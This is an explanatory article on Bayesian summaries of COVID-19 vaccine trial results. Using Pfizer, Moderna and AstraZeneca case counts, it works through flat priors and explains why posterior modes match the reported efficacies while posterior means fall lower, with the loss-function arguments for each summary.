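# Summarising a posterior for a trial result: mode, mean, credible interval and flat priors

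## A vaccine trial, its posterior distribution and the flat prior

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity, such as a vaccine's efficacy, with a probability distribution that is updated as data come in. The updated distribution after a clinical trial, called the posterior, gives a probability density for every possible value of the efficacy. Press releases and package leaflets have room only for a number, or a number and an interval, so someone has to choose a summary. The usual choices are the posterior's peak (the mode), its mean, its median, and a range that holds most of the probability (a credible interval).

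In *What is the probability that a vaccinated person is shielded from Covid-19?*, D'Agostini and Esposito (2021) reanalysed the results that Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca had published from their 2020 vaccine trials. They started each analysis from a flat prior, which treats every efficacy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the data are seen. The efficacies that the companies had announced almost exactly matched the peaks of the resulting posterior distributions. This is surprising at first sight, because Moderna and AstraZeneca had reported their uncertainty in frequentist terms, which involve no priors. D'Agostini and Esposito argued that the companies should have published the mean instead of the peak. The mean was lower in every case.

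### Efficacy and the counts behind it

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is one minus the rate ratio. The rate ratio is the infection rate in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the control group, whose members receive a placebo or an unrelated vaccine. If vaccinated people fall ill at a twentieth of the control group's rate, the rate ratio is 0.05 and VE is 95%. VE is zero if the vaccine has no effect on the infection rate and negative if it raises the rate. The headline results counted only infections with symptoms and a positive test.

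Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, objects to defining VE by each group's probability of infection, because that probability rises with the length of follow-up, which varies as people join a trial on different days. A rate avoids this problem by dividing the number of cases by the total observation time in person-years. In Pfizer's trial, each participant's observation time ran from seven days after the second dose until illness, death, loss of contact or the end of the study. The vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years and the placebo group had 162 in 2,222. The rates were therefore 3.6 and 72.9 cases per thousand person-years, giving a rate ratio of 0.0496 and a VE of 95.0%.

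Treating each rate as constant is a simplification, because the epidemic was far from steady in late 2020. Gasparini accepts it as a working tool because the results were so clear. Randomisation also helps, since a wave that affects both groups alike raises both rates but leaves their ratio about the same.

The table gives five results from the three companies. The two Moderna rows are results from one trial at two dates, which the US drug regulator presented to its advisers (FDA, 2020). AstraZeneca has two rows because some British participants received a half dose first, after a discrepancy in measuring the vaccine's concentration.

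| Trial | Cases (vaccine : control) | Reported VE | One minus the ratio of the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 8 : 162 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Moderna, interim | 5 : 90 | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Moderna, final | 11 : 185 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| AstraZeneca, low dose then standard dose | 3 : 30 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| AstraZeneca, two standard doses | 27 : 71 | 62.1% | 62.0% |

The calculation in the last column doesn't use the number of participants or the length of follow-up, but every result is within about a tenth of a point of the reported figure.

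### Why the split is nearly enough

Very few people in these trials fell ill. Pfizer's main analysis covered 36,523 people, of whom 170 became cases. The other 36,353 are good evidence about how common the disease was in those months, but they add very little about the vaccine. If the same 8 and 162 cases had come from a trial ten times as large, both rates would be a tenth as high, but VE would be the same because it depends only on their ratio.

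D'Agostini and Esposito checked this by varying the sizes of both groups together by orders of magnitude, and their results for efficacy held steady. They conclude that the results depend on the ratio of the cases and the ratio of the group sizes. The trials in the table assigned people to the two groups in equal numbers, so the ratio of the group sizes is close to one and the results depend mainly on the ratio of the cases.

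The same fact allowed outsiders to analyse Pfizer's first announcement, on 9 November 2020, which gave 94 cases and an efficacy "above 90%" but not how the cases were split between the groups or how many people were in the analysis. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Overwhelming Evidence for Vaccine Efficacy in the Pfizer Trial*, Wagenmakers and Gronau assumed 16,000 people per group, with 8 cases in the vaccine group and 86 in the placebo group. They report that other reasonable group sizes led to qualitatively the same conclusions, so the result depended mainly on the assumed split.

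The size of the counts governs precision. D'Agostini and Esposito were taken aback by the "point five" in Moderna's interim 94.5%, which rested on five vaccinated cases. A physicist's rule of thumb attaches to a count an uncertainty of about its square root, here 2.2, and that works out at roughly 94.5% give or take 2.3 points. A digit after the decimal point means little at that level. As Moderna's cases roughly doubled, its estimate hardly moved, from 94.5% to 94.1%, while the 95% confidence interval narrowed from 86.5–97.8% to 89.3–96.8%. (A confidence interval comes from a procedure that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated trials, here 95% of them.)

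### A binomial model for the case share

If we only care about how the cases split between the groups, the model can ignore everyone who isn't a case. The case share, written θ, is the probability that a given case came from the vaccine group.

To connect θ with VE, call the control group's rate r. The vaccine group's rate is then r(1 − VE). With equal follow-up, cases arrive from the two groups in proportion to these rates, so the vaccine group's share is r(1 − VE) divided by r(1 − VE) + r. The unknown r cancels:

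θ = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE), and in the other direction VE = 1 − θ/(1 − θ).

A vaccine with no effect gives θ = 1/2, since a case is then equally likely to come from either group. A VE of 30% gives 0.412, a VE of 95% gives 0.048, and a perfect vaccine gives zero. A harmful vaccine gives θ above 1/2. When follow-up differs between the groups, calculating θ requires multiplying each group's rate by its person-years. In the Pfizer trial, with 2,214 person-years in one group and 2,222 in the other, this correction changes VE by about 0.02 percentage points.

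Now let N be the total number of cases and x the number from the vaccine group. If each case is an independent draw with the same θ, like the toss of a lopsided coin, x follows the binomial distribution:

P(x | N, θ) = C(N, x) · θˣ · (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ˣ

Here C(N, x) counts the ways of picking which x of the N cases are the vaccinated ones.

Before the trial, this formula gives the probability of each possible x for a fixed θ. Once x is known, the same formula, treated as a function of θ, is called the likelihood. It gives the probability of the observed data at each value of θ. The probability of Pfizer's exact split, 8 cases out of 170, is about 14% if the true VE is 95%, 1.3% if it is 90%, and far below one in a trillion if it is 60%. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ at which the likelihood is greatest. In the binomial model it is x/N, which for Pfizer is 8/170, or 4.7%, and corresponds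 to a VE of 95.1%.

The likelihood is not a probability distribution for θ. Its values across all θ need not add up to one, and each value is the probability of the observed split given that θ, whereas the reader wants to know about the vaccine.

Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, reconstructed Pfizer's published interval from the case-share model but said that it would not have been their first choice. The trial enrolled two groups of healthy people and waited to see who fell ill, rather than collecting 170 cases and sorting them into groups, so the natural model has two infection probabilities, one per group, with a binomial count in each. When Ji and Yuan gave both models priors that add nothing to the observed counts, the results agreed to the last reported digit, with a mean VE of 95.0% and a 95% interval from 90.9% to 97.9%. The case-share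 model therefore loses almost nothing here, and it has one unknown instead of two.

### From a beta prior to a beta posterior

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, the probability distribution that the analyst gives the unknown quantity θ before using the trial data. To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the height of the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ, then rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior.

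For binomial data the convenient priors are beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. A large a relative to b pushes the curve towards 1, a large b pushes it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower. When a and b are both 1, both exponents are zero and the height is the same everywhere. Beta(1, 1) is therefore the flat, or uniform, prior for the case share.

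The convenience is that the likelihood has the same form. Multiplying the two means adding exponents:

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θˣ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ˣ = θᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ᴺ⁻ˣ⁻¹

This is another beta curve, Beta(a + x, b + N − x). The factor C(N, x) drops out in the rescaling because it does not involve θ. Updating adds the vaccine group's cases to the first parameter and the control group's cases to the second. With Pfizer's counts, the flat prior Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1 + 8, 1 + 162), which is Beta(9, 163).

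The final posterior is the same whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. "Prior" means prior to a given batch of data, so the posterior from one batch can serve as the prior for the next. Moderna's interim count of 5 cases in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group updates Beta(1, 1) to Beta(6, 91). The final count added 6 cases in the vaccine group and 95 in the placebo group, which updates Beta(6, 91) to Beta(12, 186). Updating Beta(1, 1) in one step with the full totals of 11 and 185 gives the same result.

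A flat prior is a modelling convenience that few people would defend as an honest opinion. D'Agostini and Esposito, who used one, say nobody thinks that a vaccine that has reached a large final trial is as likely to be worthless as perfect, but they regard flatness as harmless when the data dominate. Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale. Beta(1, 1) is flat in the case share, D'Agostini and Esposito's prior was flat in VE, and the beta prior specified in Pfizer's protocol was close to flat in the case share.

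### Four ways to summarise the curve

The posterior mode is the value with the highest posterior density. The posterior mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by the posterior. The posterior median has half the posterior probability on each side. A credible interval contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability, and the common central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability outside at each end.

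For Pfizer's Beta(9, 163), the mode of the case share is 4.7%, the median 5.1% and the mean 5.2%, and the central 95% credible interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. The ends of the interval convert directly to VEs of 97.5% and 90.1%, because a larger case share always means a lower efficacy. The median also converts directly, but the mode and mean have to be recalculated on the VE scale.

When a posterior is symmetrical with a single peak, its mode, median and mean coincide, so it doesn't matter which one is reported. Posteriors for an effective vaccine are lopsided because VE cannot exceed 100% but can be much lower. AstraZeneca's low-dose group, with 3 cases among the vaccinated against 30 among the controls, shows this best. Under a prior flat in VE, the posterior peaks at 90%. Seven points above the peak, at 97%, the curve is about a quarter of its maximum height, while seven points below,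 at 83%, it is nearly two thirds.

The reason is the small number of cases among the vaccinated. With 30 control cases, we would expect about six vaccinated cases if VE were 80%, and about one if it were 97%. Observing three cases is somewhat more likely when six are expected than when one is, so a VE of 80% is more plausible than 97% even though it is further from the peak.

Such a curve is left-skewed, with its peak near the right-hand end and a long tail to the left. The tail lowers the mean, because every value in it enters the average, but doesn't affect where the peak is. In D'Agostini and Esposito's analysis of this group, the mean is 86.1% and the median lies between the mean and the peak.

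## Why the peak under a flat prior equals the reported efficacy

A posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled by a constant. If the prior has the same height at every VE from 0 to 100%, that height is a constant too. The posterior is then the likelihood curve on a different vertical scale, so it peaks at the same VE. The posterior mode under a flat prior is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate, as long as that estimate lies within the range the prior covers.

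Maximum likelihood is a standard frequentist method that needs no prior. A company that never chose a prior can therefore publish an estimate that exactly matches the peak of someone else's flat-prior posterior. We still need to show that the maximum likelihood estimate of VE is one minus the ratio of the case counts. This takes a little work because the trial has a second unknown, the background rate at which unvaccinated people fall ill.

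### Averaging over the background rate

The case-share model avoids the background rate by ignoring everyone who isn't a case. The alternative is to keep the background rate in the model and average over its possible values. Wibbens (2020) did this in *What Is the Uncertainty in Efficacy of COVID-19 Vaccines?*, a short medRxiv preprint dated 3 December 2020 and based on the companies' press releases.

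Let λ be the number of cases we would expect in the control group. We would then expect (1 − VE)λ cases in a vaccine group of the same size. Let x and y be the observed numbers of cases in the vaccine and control groups. Wibbens treated both counts as Poisson, the usual distribution for the number of rare, independent events, in which the probability of observing k events when m are expected is mᵏ · exp(−m) / k!. This assumption is reasonable because only one or a few percent of the participants fell ill.

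Multiplying the two Poisson probabilities and dropping the factorials, which contain no unknowns, gives the likelihood:

(1 − VE)ˣ · λˣ⁺ʸ · exp(−(2 − VE)λ)

Wibbens gave VE a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and λ a prior proportional to 1/λ. The 1/λ prior is flat in the logarithm of λ, so it gives the range from 10 to 100 expected cases the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. Its total over all positive λ is infinite, so it is "improper", but the posterior is a proper distribution in all of these trials.

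Multiplying by 1/λ lowers the power of λ by one. To get a posterior for VE alone, Wibbens integrated the product over all values of λ. Substituting u = (2 − VE)λ turns the integral into

∫ λˣ⁺ʸ⁻¹ · exp(−(2 − VE)λ) dλ = (2 − VE)⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾ · ∫ uˣ⁺ʸ⁻¹ · exp(−u) du

The integral on the right is a number that doesn't depend on VE, so it disappears into the constant. That leaves

posterior(VE) ∝ (1 − VE)ˣ / (2 − VE)ˣ⁺ʸ

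The peak is easier to find from the logarithm, which has its maximum at the same place:

log posterior = x · log(1 − VE) − (x + y) · log(2 − VE) + constant

Its slope is −x/(1 − VE) + (x + y)/(2 − VE). Setting the slope to zero gives (x + y)(1 − VE) = x(2 − VE), which simplifies to y(1 − VE) = x. The posterior therefore peaks at

VE = 1 − x/y

The posterior's slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so the posterior has only one peak. For Pfizer's 8 and 162 cases, the peak is at 95.1%.

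The maximum likelihood estimate is the same. A frequentist can eliminate λ by setting it, for each VE, to the value that makes the data most probable, (x + y)/(2 − VE). Substituting this value into the likelihood gives the same function of VE as Wibbens's integral, up to a constant factor. The binomial likelihood θˣ(1 − θ)ʸ of the case-share model also gives this function when θ is replaced by (1 − VE)/(2 − VE). With these priors and equal groups, the curve is exactly the same whether the model includes the background rate or ignores it.

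Wibbens also needed the formula in reverse, because AstraZeneca's announcement of 23 November didn't split the cases between vaccine and control. It gave a total of 131 cases and efficacies of 90% and 62% for the two dosing groups and 70% for both combined. If one minus the ratio of the counts is about 70%, the 131 cases must divide into 30 for vaccine and 101 for control. To give about 90% and 62%, the dosing groups must then have had 3 against 30 and 27 against 71. AstraZeneca's full results of 8 December contained exactly these counts.

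### A model of exposure and shielding

D'Agostini and Esposito modelled individual people instead of rates. Each participant has some probability of being "assaulted" by the virus, meaning exposed in a way that would infect an unprotected person. This assault probability combines the effects of how common the virus is where the participant lives and the participant's behaviour, age and health. It is the same in both groups because the groups differ only in what they were injected with.

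The model then has three steps:

1. In each group, the number of assaulted people follows a binomial distribution, given the group's size and the assault probability.
2. In the placebo group, every assaulted person becomes a case.
3. In the vaccine group, the vaccine shields each assaulted person with a probability that plays the role of VE. Those it fails to shield become cases.

The trial provides the group sizes and case counts. The assault probability, the shielding probability and the number of assaulted people in the vaccine group are unknown. D'Agostini and Esposito gave uniform priors to the two probabilities and computed the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates a long series of values for the unknowns, with each value appearing roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. A histogram of the simulated shielding probabilities approximates the posterior for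 VE.

For Pfizer, the simulated number of assaulted people in the vaccine group, meaning those who met the virus in a way that would have made them ill without protection, was 160 ± 18. This is close to the 162 cases in the placebo group. Of these roughly 160 vaccinated people, 8 fell ill, so the shielding probability is roughly 95%.

The next table compares their posterior means with the companies' figures. The standard deviation measures the width of the posterior.

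| Trial | Reported VE | Posterior mean | Gap (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Moderna, interim | 94.5% | 93.3% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Moderna, final | 94.1% | 93.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| AstraZeneca, low dose then standard dose | 90.0% | 86.1% | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| AstraZeneca, two standard doses | 62.1% | 59.9% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

D'Agostini and Esposito plotted the five posteriors and drew the reported efficacies as vertical lines, each of which ran through a peak. The posterior means are all lower, by a quarter to a half of a standard deviation.

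These means can be checked without a simulation. When infections are rare, the exposure model reduces to the Poisson model with a flat prior on the background rate. For groups of equal size, the mean rate ratio is then (x + 1)/(y − 1). This is 9/161, or 5.6%, for Pfizer, so the mean VE is 94.4%. For AstraZeneca's low-dose group it is 4/29, so the mean VE is 86.2%. The remaining difference of 0.1 percentage points comes from the slightly unequal group sizes.

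The formula also explains why the gap varies so much between trials. Most of the gap comes from the extra case in x + 1. One more vaccinated case raises the rate ratio by 1/162 in Pfizer's trial, which lowers efficacy by 0.6 points. In AstraZeneca's low-dose group, it raises the ratio by 1/30, which lowers efficacy by 3.3 points.

### How far the background rate moves the peak

Wibbens used a 1/λ prior for the background, and D'Agostini and Esposito used a uniform one, so their posteriors can't peak in exactly the same place. D'Agostini (2020) gives the general answer in *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes*, a paper about comparing rates from small numbers of events, which are common in particle physics.

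Suppose that the prior on the background rate is proportional to λᵏ⁻¹ and that the prior on the rate ratio is flat. With equal follow-up, the peak of the rate ratio is then at

x / (y + k)

Setting k to 0 gives Wibbens's 1/λ prior and a peak at x/y, while setting k to 1 gives a flat prior on the background rate λ and a peak at x/(y + 1). Each control case contributes a factor of λ to the likelihood, and changing the prior from 1/λ to flat also adds a factor of λ, so it shifts the peak just as one more control case would.

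D'Agostini also considered putting flat priors on the two groups' rates and calculating their ratio afterwards. The peak is then at x/(y + 2). The vaccine group's rate is the rate ratio times the background rate λ, so rewriting its flat prior in terms of the ratio introduces another factor of λ. For a given λ, the prior is still flat in the ratio, so the general formula applies with k = 2.

Converted to VE, the peaks are as follows:

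| Trial | Cases (vaccine : control) | 1/λ prior on background | Flat prior on background | Flat priors on both rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 8 : 162 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Moderna, final | 11 : 185 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| AstraZeneca, low dose then standard dose | 3 : 30 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| AstraZeneca, two standard doses | 27 : 71 | 62.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |

For Pfizer and Moderna, the choice leaves the peak unchanged to one decimal place. For AstraZeneca, it moves the peak by at most about a point, which is small compared with the posteriors' standard deviations of 7.5 and 9 points. Such a shift would not be visible on a plot, so D'Agostini and Esposito's peaks appeared to fall exactly on the published figures.

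### Does a match reveal a flat prior?

D'Agostini and Esposito argued that, since the peaks coincide with the reported efficacies, the companies must have used either a flat prior or frequentist methods that imply one. Because Pfizer had published a credible interval, which is a Bayesian quantity, they concluded that its prior must have been uniform.

Pfizer's trial protocol specified a non-uniform prior, Beta(0.700102, 1), for the case share θ. The prior has a mean that corresponds to a VE of 30% and a density proportional to θ⁻⁰·³, which rises without limit as θ approaches zero, where VE is 100%.

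The reported efficacy of 95.0% is one minus the observed ratio of the two illness rates, 3.6 and 72.9 cases per thousand person-years, so it did not depend on the posterior or the prior. Pfizer used the Bayesian model for the credible interval and for the probability that VE exceeds 30%. Ji and Yuan, who reconstructed the analysis, also identify the reported efficacy as the observed value and recommend publishing the posterior mean alongside it.

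We can work out what Pfizer would have announced if it had summarised its posterior. Adding the 8 and 162 cases to the prior gives Beta(8.700102, 163) for the case share. When the case share follows Beta(a, b), the rate ratio θ/(1 − θ) follows a distribution known as the beta prime, for which D'Agostini gives the peak and the mean:

peak = (a − 1)/(b + 1), mean = a/(b − 1)

The posterior for the rate ratio peaks at 7.70/164, or 4.7%, so the posterior for VE peaks at about 95.3%. The mean rate ratio is 8.70/162, or 5.4%, which gives the mean VE of 94.6% that Ji and Yuan report. The median VE is about 94.8%, and none of these three VE values rounds to 95.0%.

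D'Agostini and Esposito's inference was therefore wrong about Pfizer's prior and about where the number came from. The mistake was easy to make because the prior was so weak. Senn (2021), a statistician who specialises in clinical trials, calculated that its variance is about 1/11, against 1/12 for the uniform distribution. He suggests measuring the information in a prior by comparing its variance with that of a proportion observed in a small sample. By that measure, Pfizer's prior holds less information than three cases would, and the trial had 170. The prior shifted the peak by about 0.3 points in a posterior with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Senn concludes that a prior with a large enough variance scarcely affects the result.

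If the model allows for different follow-up times in the two groups, a prior flat in VE combined with a 1/λ prior on the background rate puts the peak at exactly the observed rate ratio. A Bayesian who reports that peak and a frequentist who divides one rate by the other will therefore agree to every decimal place, so readers can tell which method was used only if the paper describes it.

The inference is more accurate for Moderna and AstraZeneca, because it allowed for frequentist methods, and Senn confirms that both companies specified frequentist analyses in their protocols. But the claim that such methods imply a flat prior is too strong. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer whether the analyst works with VE or the case share. With a prior flat in VE, the posterior for VE peaks at 1 − x/y. With a prior flat in the case share, the posterior for the case share peaks at x/(x + y), which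 converts to the same efficacy. These two priors represent different beliefs about the vaccine, and reporting 1 − x/y does not commit a company to either.

A match means that the published figure is the observed rate ratio, or very close to it, and that any prior behind it had little influence compared with the data. D'Agostini and Esposito also took the match as reassurance that their simple model was valid. It is a good check on their simulation and on how they connected cases to efficacy, but much weaker evidence for the model's assumptions about people, such as equal exposure in both groups. The companies' estimates come from the same case counts, so the two sets of figures would agree even if vaccinated people had been taking more risks.

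### When the peak and the reported figure differ

The agreement depends on having a reasonable number of cases. D'Agostini's most extreme example has one event in each group, so the observed rate ratio is 1 and the observed VE is zero. With flat priors on both rates, the posterior for the ratio peaks at 1/3 and has a mean of 2, which correspond to VEs of 67% and −100%. D'Agostini finds that the peak, the mean and the observed ratio become approximately equal only when both counts are above about a hundred. The vaccine trials had far fewer cases than that in their vaccine groups, but their peaks still matched the reported efficacy because the peak's position depends on adding one or two to the control count, which was much larger.

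If a prior covers only efficacies from 0 to 100%, the posterior can't peak at a negative value. AstraZeneca's results include a small category of participants who tested positive but had none of the main symptoms. Among those who had received only standard doses, there were 12 such cases in the vaccine group and 9 in the control group, counting from three weeks after the first dose. The company reported an efficacy of −32.8%, with a confidence interval from −215% to 44%. Under Wibbens's prior, the posterior for these counts peaks at zero, the lowest value the prior allows.

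Informative priors also move the peak away from the observed ratio, and they move it further when there are fewer cases. D'Agostini and Esposito noticed that beta distributions fit their posteriors for VE closely, which gives a quick way to add an expert's opinion afterwards. If the flat-prior posterior is approximately Beta(r, s) and the expert's prior is Beta(r₀, s₀), the new posterior is Beta(r + r₀ − 1, s + s₀ − 1). If an expert expected an efficacy of around 60% and expressed this as Beta(6, 4), Pfizer's peak would fall from 95.0% to 93.3%, and the peak for AstraZeneca's low-dose group from about 90% to 81%.

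Outside information about the background rate can have a similar effect, even with a flat prior on VE. Suppose an analyst of AstraZeneca's low-dose group added data on other unvaccinated people, with 30 cases in twice the control group's follow-up time. The combined data would have 60 cases in three times the original follow-up, so the expected number of control cases would drop from 30 to 20. With 3 vaccinated cases, the peak would move from 90% to 85%, even though the rate ratio observed in the trial would be the same.

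The last complication is that AstraZeneca's published efficacies came from a regression, a model that estimated the vaccine's effect while adjusting for participants' age group, study and length of follow-up. The adjustment hardly affected the main results. Efficacies calculated from the raw illness rates are 90.0% and 62.1%, the same as the regression's to one decimal place, as one would hope in a randomised trial.

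Adjustment mattered more in a smaller comparison of British participants aged 18 to 55 who received two standard doses more than eight weeks apart. There were 8 cases among 1,407 people in the vaccine group and 26 among 1,512 in the control group. One minus the ratio of the counts is 69.2%. Allowing for the unequal group sizes lowers this to 66.9%. AstraZeneca reported 65.6%, from a regression that also adjusted for body-mass index, ethnicity and whether the participant worked in health care. A flat-prior analysis of the two counts would miss the reported figure by more than three points. To reproduce it, the analyst would need the individual records and a model that includes the same characteristics.

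## What the mode says and what the mean says

For AstraZeneca's low-dose group, the flat-prior posterior has a mode of about 90% and a mean of about 86%. Both come from the same 33 cases, so which one to publish depends on how readers want to use the number, not on more careful analysis of the data.

### Height and probability

On a continuous scale, any exact value of VE has probability zero, so it is misleading to call the posterior mode "the most probable value", as people often do. Only a range of values can have a probability above zero. For a narrow range, that probability is roughly the height of the curve times the width of the range.

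Under the priors that D'Agostini and Esposito used, Pfizer's posterior has a peak height of about 0.22 per percentage point, so the probability that VE is within 0.05 points of the peak is about 2%. The probability that it is between 94% and 96% is about 42%. The curve for AstraZeneca's low-dose group is lower and wider, with a probability of 0.6% within 0.05 points of the peak and 13% within one point. A narrow range around the peak is more probable than any other range of the same width, but sometimes only slightly. In the low-dose group, the curve at the mean, 86.1%, is still 82% as high as at the peak.

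We also can't infer the rest of the curve from the position of its peak. About two thirds of the low-dose posterior lies below the peak, and 18% lies below a VE of 80%. If we moved that 18% ten points lower, the mean would fall by 1.8 points but the peak would not move.

### Zero–one loss

Statisticians justify a point estimate with a loss function, a rule for measuring how bad each possible error is. The best estimate is the one with the smallest average loss over the posterior.

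The mode minimises expected zero–one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any wrong one. *Probable Points and Credible Intervals, Part 2* (Bååth, 2015) gives the example of someone defusing a bomb who must cut the green, blue or red wire. Every wrong wire is equally bad, so the expected loss is one minus the probability that the chosen wire is right, and the best choice is the most probable wire.

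This doesn't work directly for VE because every exact value has probability zero, so every estimate is certain to be wrong and has the same expected loss. The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance, so that the loss is zero if the estimate is within, say, five points of the truth, and one otherwise. The best estimate is then the midpoint of the ten-point range with the most probability, which Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* calls the modal interval. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the midpoint moves to the peak.

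For AstraZeneca's low-dose group, the best estimates are as follows:

| Tolerance on each side | Best estimate of VE | Probability of being within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 86.9% | 87% |
| 5 points | 89.4% | 57% |
| 1 point | 90.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 points | 90.3% | 1.3% |

The limit is 90.3% instead of 90.0% because these calculations use a flat prior on the background rate. With a tolerance of ten points, the best estimate is less than a point from the mean. The mode is the best estimate only for someone who wants to be almost exactly right, doesn't care how large a miss is, and accepts that they will almost certainly miss.

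### When the limit fails

The estimate most likely to fall within a given tolerance of the true value does not always approach the posterior's peak as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Bassett and Deride (2016) constructed a continuous posterior for which it does not, in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*. Textbooks often present this convergence as obvious; *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016), for example, calls it clear.

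The curve is highest at zero, where it rises to a sharp tip of height 1. It also has flat-topped bumps at 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The bumps get narrower as their heights approach 1 (a half, three quarters, seven eighths and so on). A narrow window centred on zero loses some probability because the curve falls away steeply from the tip. For windows as narrow as we like, a bump far along the scale is wide enough to fill the window and almost as high as the tip, so the window captures more probability there. As the tolerance shrinks, the best estimate can therefore keep moving to more distant bumps instead of approaching zero.

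The usual argument fails because it checks only that the rescaled probability in the window approaches the height of the curve at each point. That doesn't guarantee that the two have their highest points close together. Bassett and Deride found that estimates close to the curve's peak always have an expected loss close to the minimum, but the optimal estimate may still be far from the peak.

They also proved that the limit holds if the values where the curve is above some height lie in a bounded range and are not just isolated points. Every curve with a single peak meets this condition. VE posteriors in these trials have one peak and lie between 0 and 100%, so the peak is the limit of the best estimates.

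It is still only a limit, and no ordinary loss function can replace it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no single loss function has its smallest expected value at the mode for every continuous curve with one peak. Suppose a posterior is almost level between 80% and 95%, with a tiny rise at either 85% or 90% that puts the mode there. The expected loss would have to be lower for 85% on the first curve and lower for 90% on the second. As the rises shrink to nothing, both curves become the same level curve, so the two estimates must have equal expected losses on it. They repeat this for every interval containing both values, and eventually show that the loss function can't distinguish between the two estimates.

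Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, had already ruled out indirect ways of constructing a loss function for the mode over a wider class of distributions. As a result, no scoring rule always rewards forecasters for reporting their true mode, whereas squared error does this for the mean.

### Reasons to report the peak

The best defence of the peak is that, under a flat prior, it is the maximum likelihood estimate, so it summarises the data without adding anything from the prior. This defence doesn't rely on loss functions. Any reader can check AstraZeneca's 90% by dividing 3 by 30 and subtracting the result from 1. Someone who distrusts flat priors, or Bayesian methods altogether, can still use the estimate.

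This is especially useful to people who combine trials. Suppose that ten trials each had 3 cases in the vaccine group and 30 in the control group. Each would have a posterior mean of 86.2%, so the average of the ten means would also be 86.2%. But a single analysis of the pooled data, with 30 cases in the vaccine group and 300 in the control group, gives a mean of 89.6%. The average is too low because it includes the effect of the flat prior ten times. The peaks don't have this problem, since they are at about 90% in each trial and in the pooled analysis.

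In some fields, the mode performs better than the mean. In *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, Burger and Lucka (2014) reconstructed an image of small bright spots from a blurred and noisy version, estimating about a million unknown pixel values. The mode came very close to the original image, whereas the mean was blurred and left some spots merged. Burger and Lucka also found cost functions for which the mode is the best estimate exactly, rather than only in a limit.

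Their proof covers models with Gaussian noise and any log-concave prior (one whose logarithm never curves upwards, such as a Gaussian). The impossibility theorem rules out a single loss function that works for every continuous curve with one peak, so it doesn't conflict with this proof, whose loss function changes with the model. These results are a good reason not to dismiss modes in general, but they don't help much with a vaccine trial, which has one quantity of interest and a posterior that is lopsided because of small counts.

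### Squared error and the mean

Squared error makes the cost of an estimate the square of its distance from the truth, so an error of eight points costs sixteen times as much as an error of two. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, and *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (2020) proves this in a few lines. Let m be the posterior mean of VE and d any estimate we might report. Split the error into two parts:

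d − VE = (d − m) + (m − VE)

Now square both sides and average over the posterior, writing E for the average:

E[(d − VE)²] = (d − m)² + 2(d − m) · E[m − VE] + E[(m − VE)²]

The average of m − VE is zero because m is the mean, so the middle term disappears. The last term is the posterior variance, which doesn't depend on d. That leaves

expected squared error = (d − m)² + variance

This is smallest when d equals m, and reporting any other value increases it by (d − m)². For Pfizer, reporting 95.0% instead of 94.4% adds 0.6², or 0.36, to a variance of 1.9², or 3.6, an increase of 10%. For AstraZeneca's low-dose group, reporting 90.0% instead of 86.1% adds 15 to a variance of 56, an increase of 27%.

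Squaring the errors is a choice, and using their absolute size instead leads to the median. Lancaster University notes that critics think squared error penalises large errors too heavily. Bååth gives an example in which a robot has gone missing on a 120-mile strip of land and is probably in the forest at one end or on the plains at the other. Minimising squared error would mean searching the mountains in between, where the robot is unlikely to be. A VE posterior with a single peak doesn't have this problem, but the example shows that minimising squared error isn't always sensible.

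A more serious difficulty for vaccines is that squared error in VE treats the step from 60% to 62% as equal to the step from 96% to 98%. D'Agostini and Esposito themselves point out that a vaccine with 96% efficacy lets through twice as many infections as one with 98%. An analyst who agrees can measure each error as a percentage of the true rate ratio. This is weighted squared error, for which Lancaster University gives the general solution, a weighted mean. In the model with a flat prior on the background rate, the best estimate of the rate ratio becomes (x − 1)/(y + 1), where x and y are the cases in the vaccine and control groups. That gives a VE of 95.7% for Pfizer and 93.5% for AstraZeneca's low-dose group, both above the peak.

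So squared error is a reason to report the mean only if a percentage point of efficacy matters equally at every level. In *Point summary of posterior simulations?*, Gelman calls discussions of such losses "unpleasantly theoretical" and would prefer to see real costs and benefits. For vaccines, the obvious cost is the number of people who fall ill, and D'Agostini and Esposito start their argument there.

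### The next vaccinated person

D'Agostini and Esposito consider the probability that the vaccine protects a person who was not in the trial, is vaccinated, and is then exposed to the virus in a way that would infect an unprotected person.

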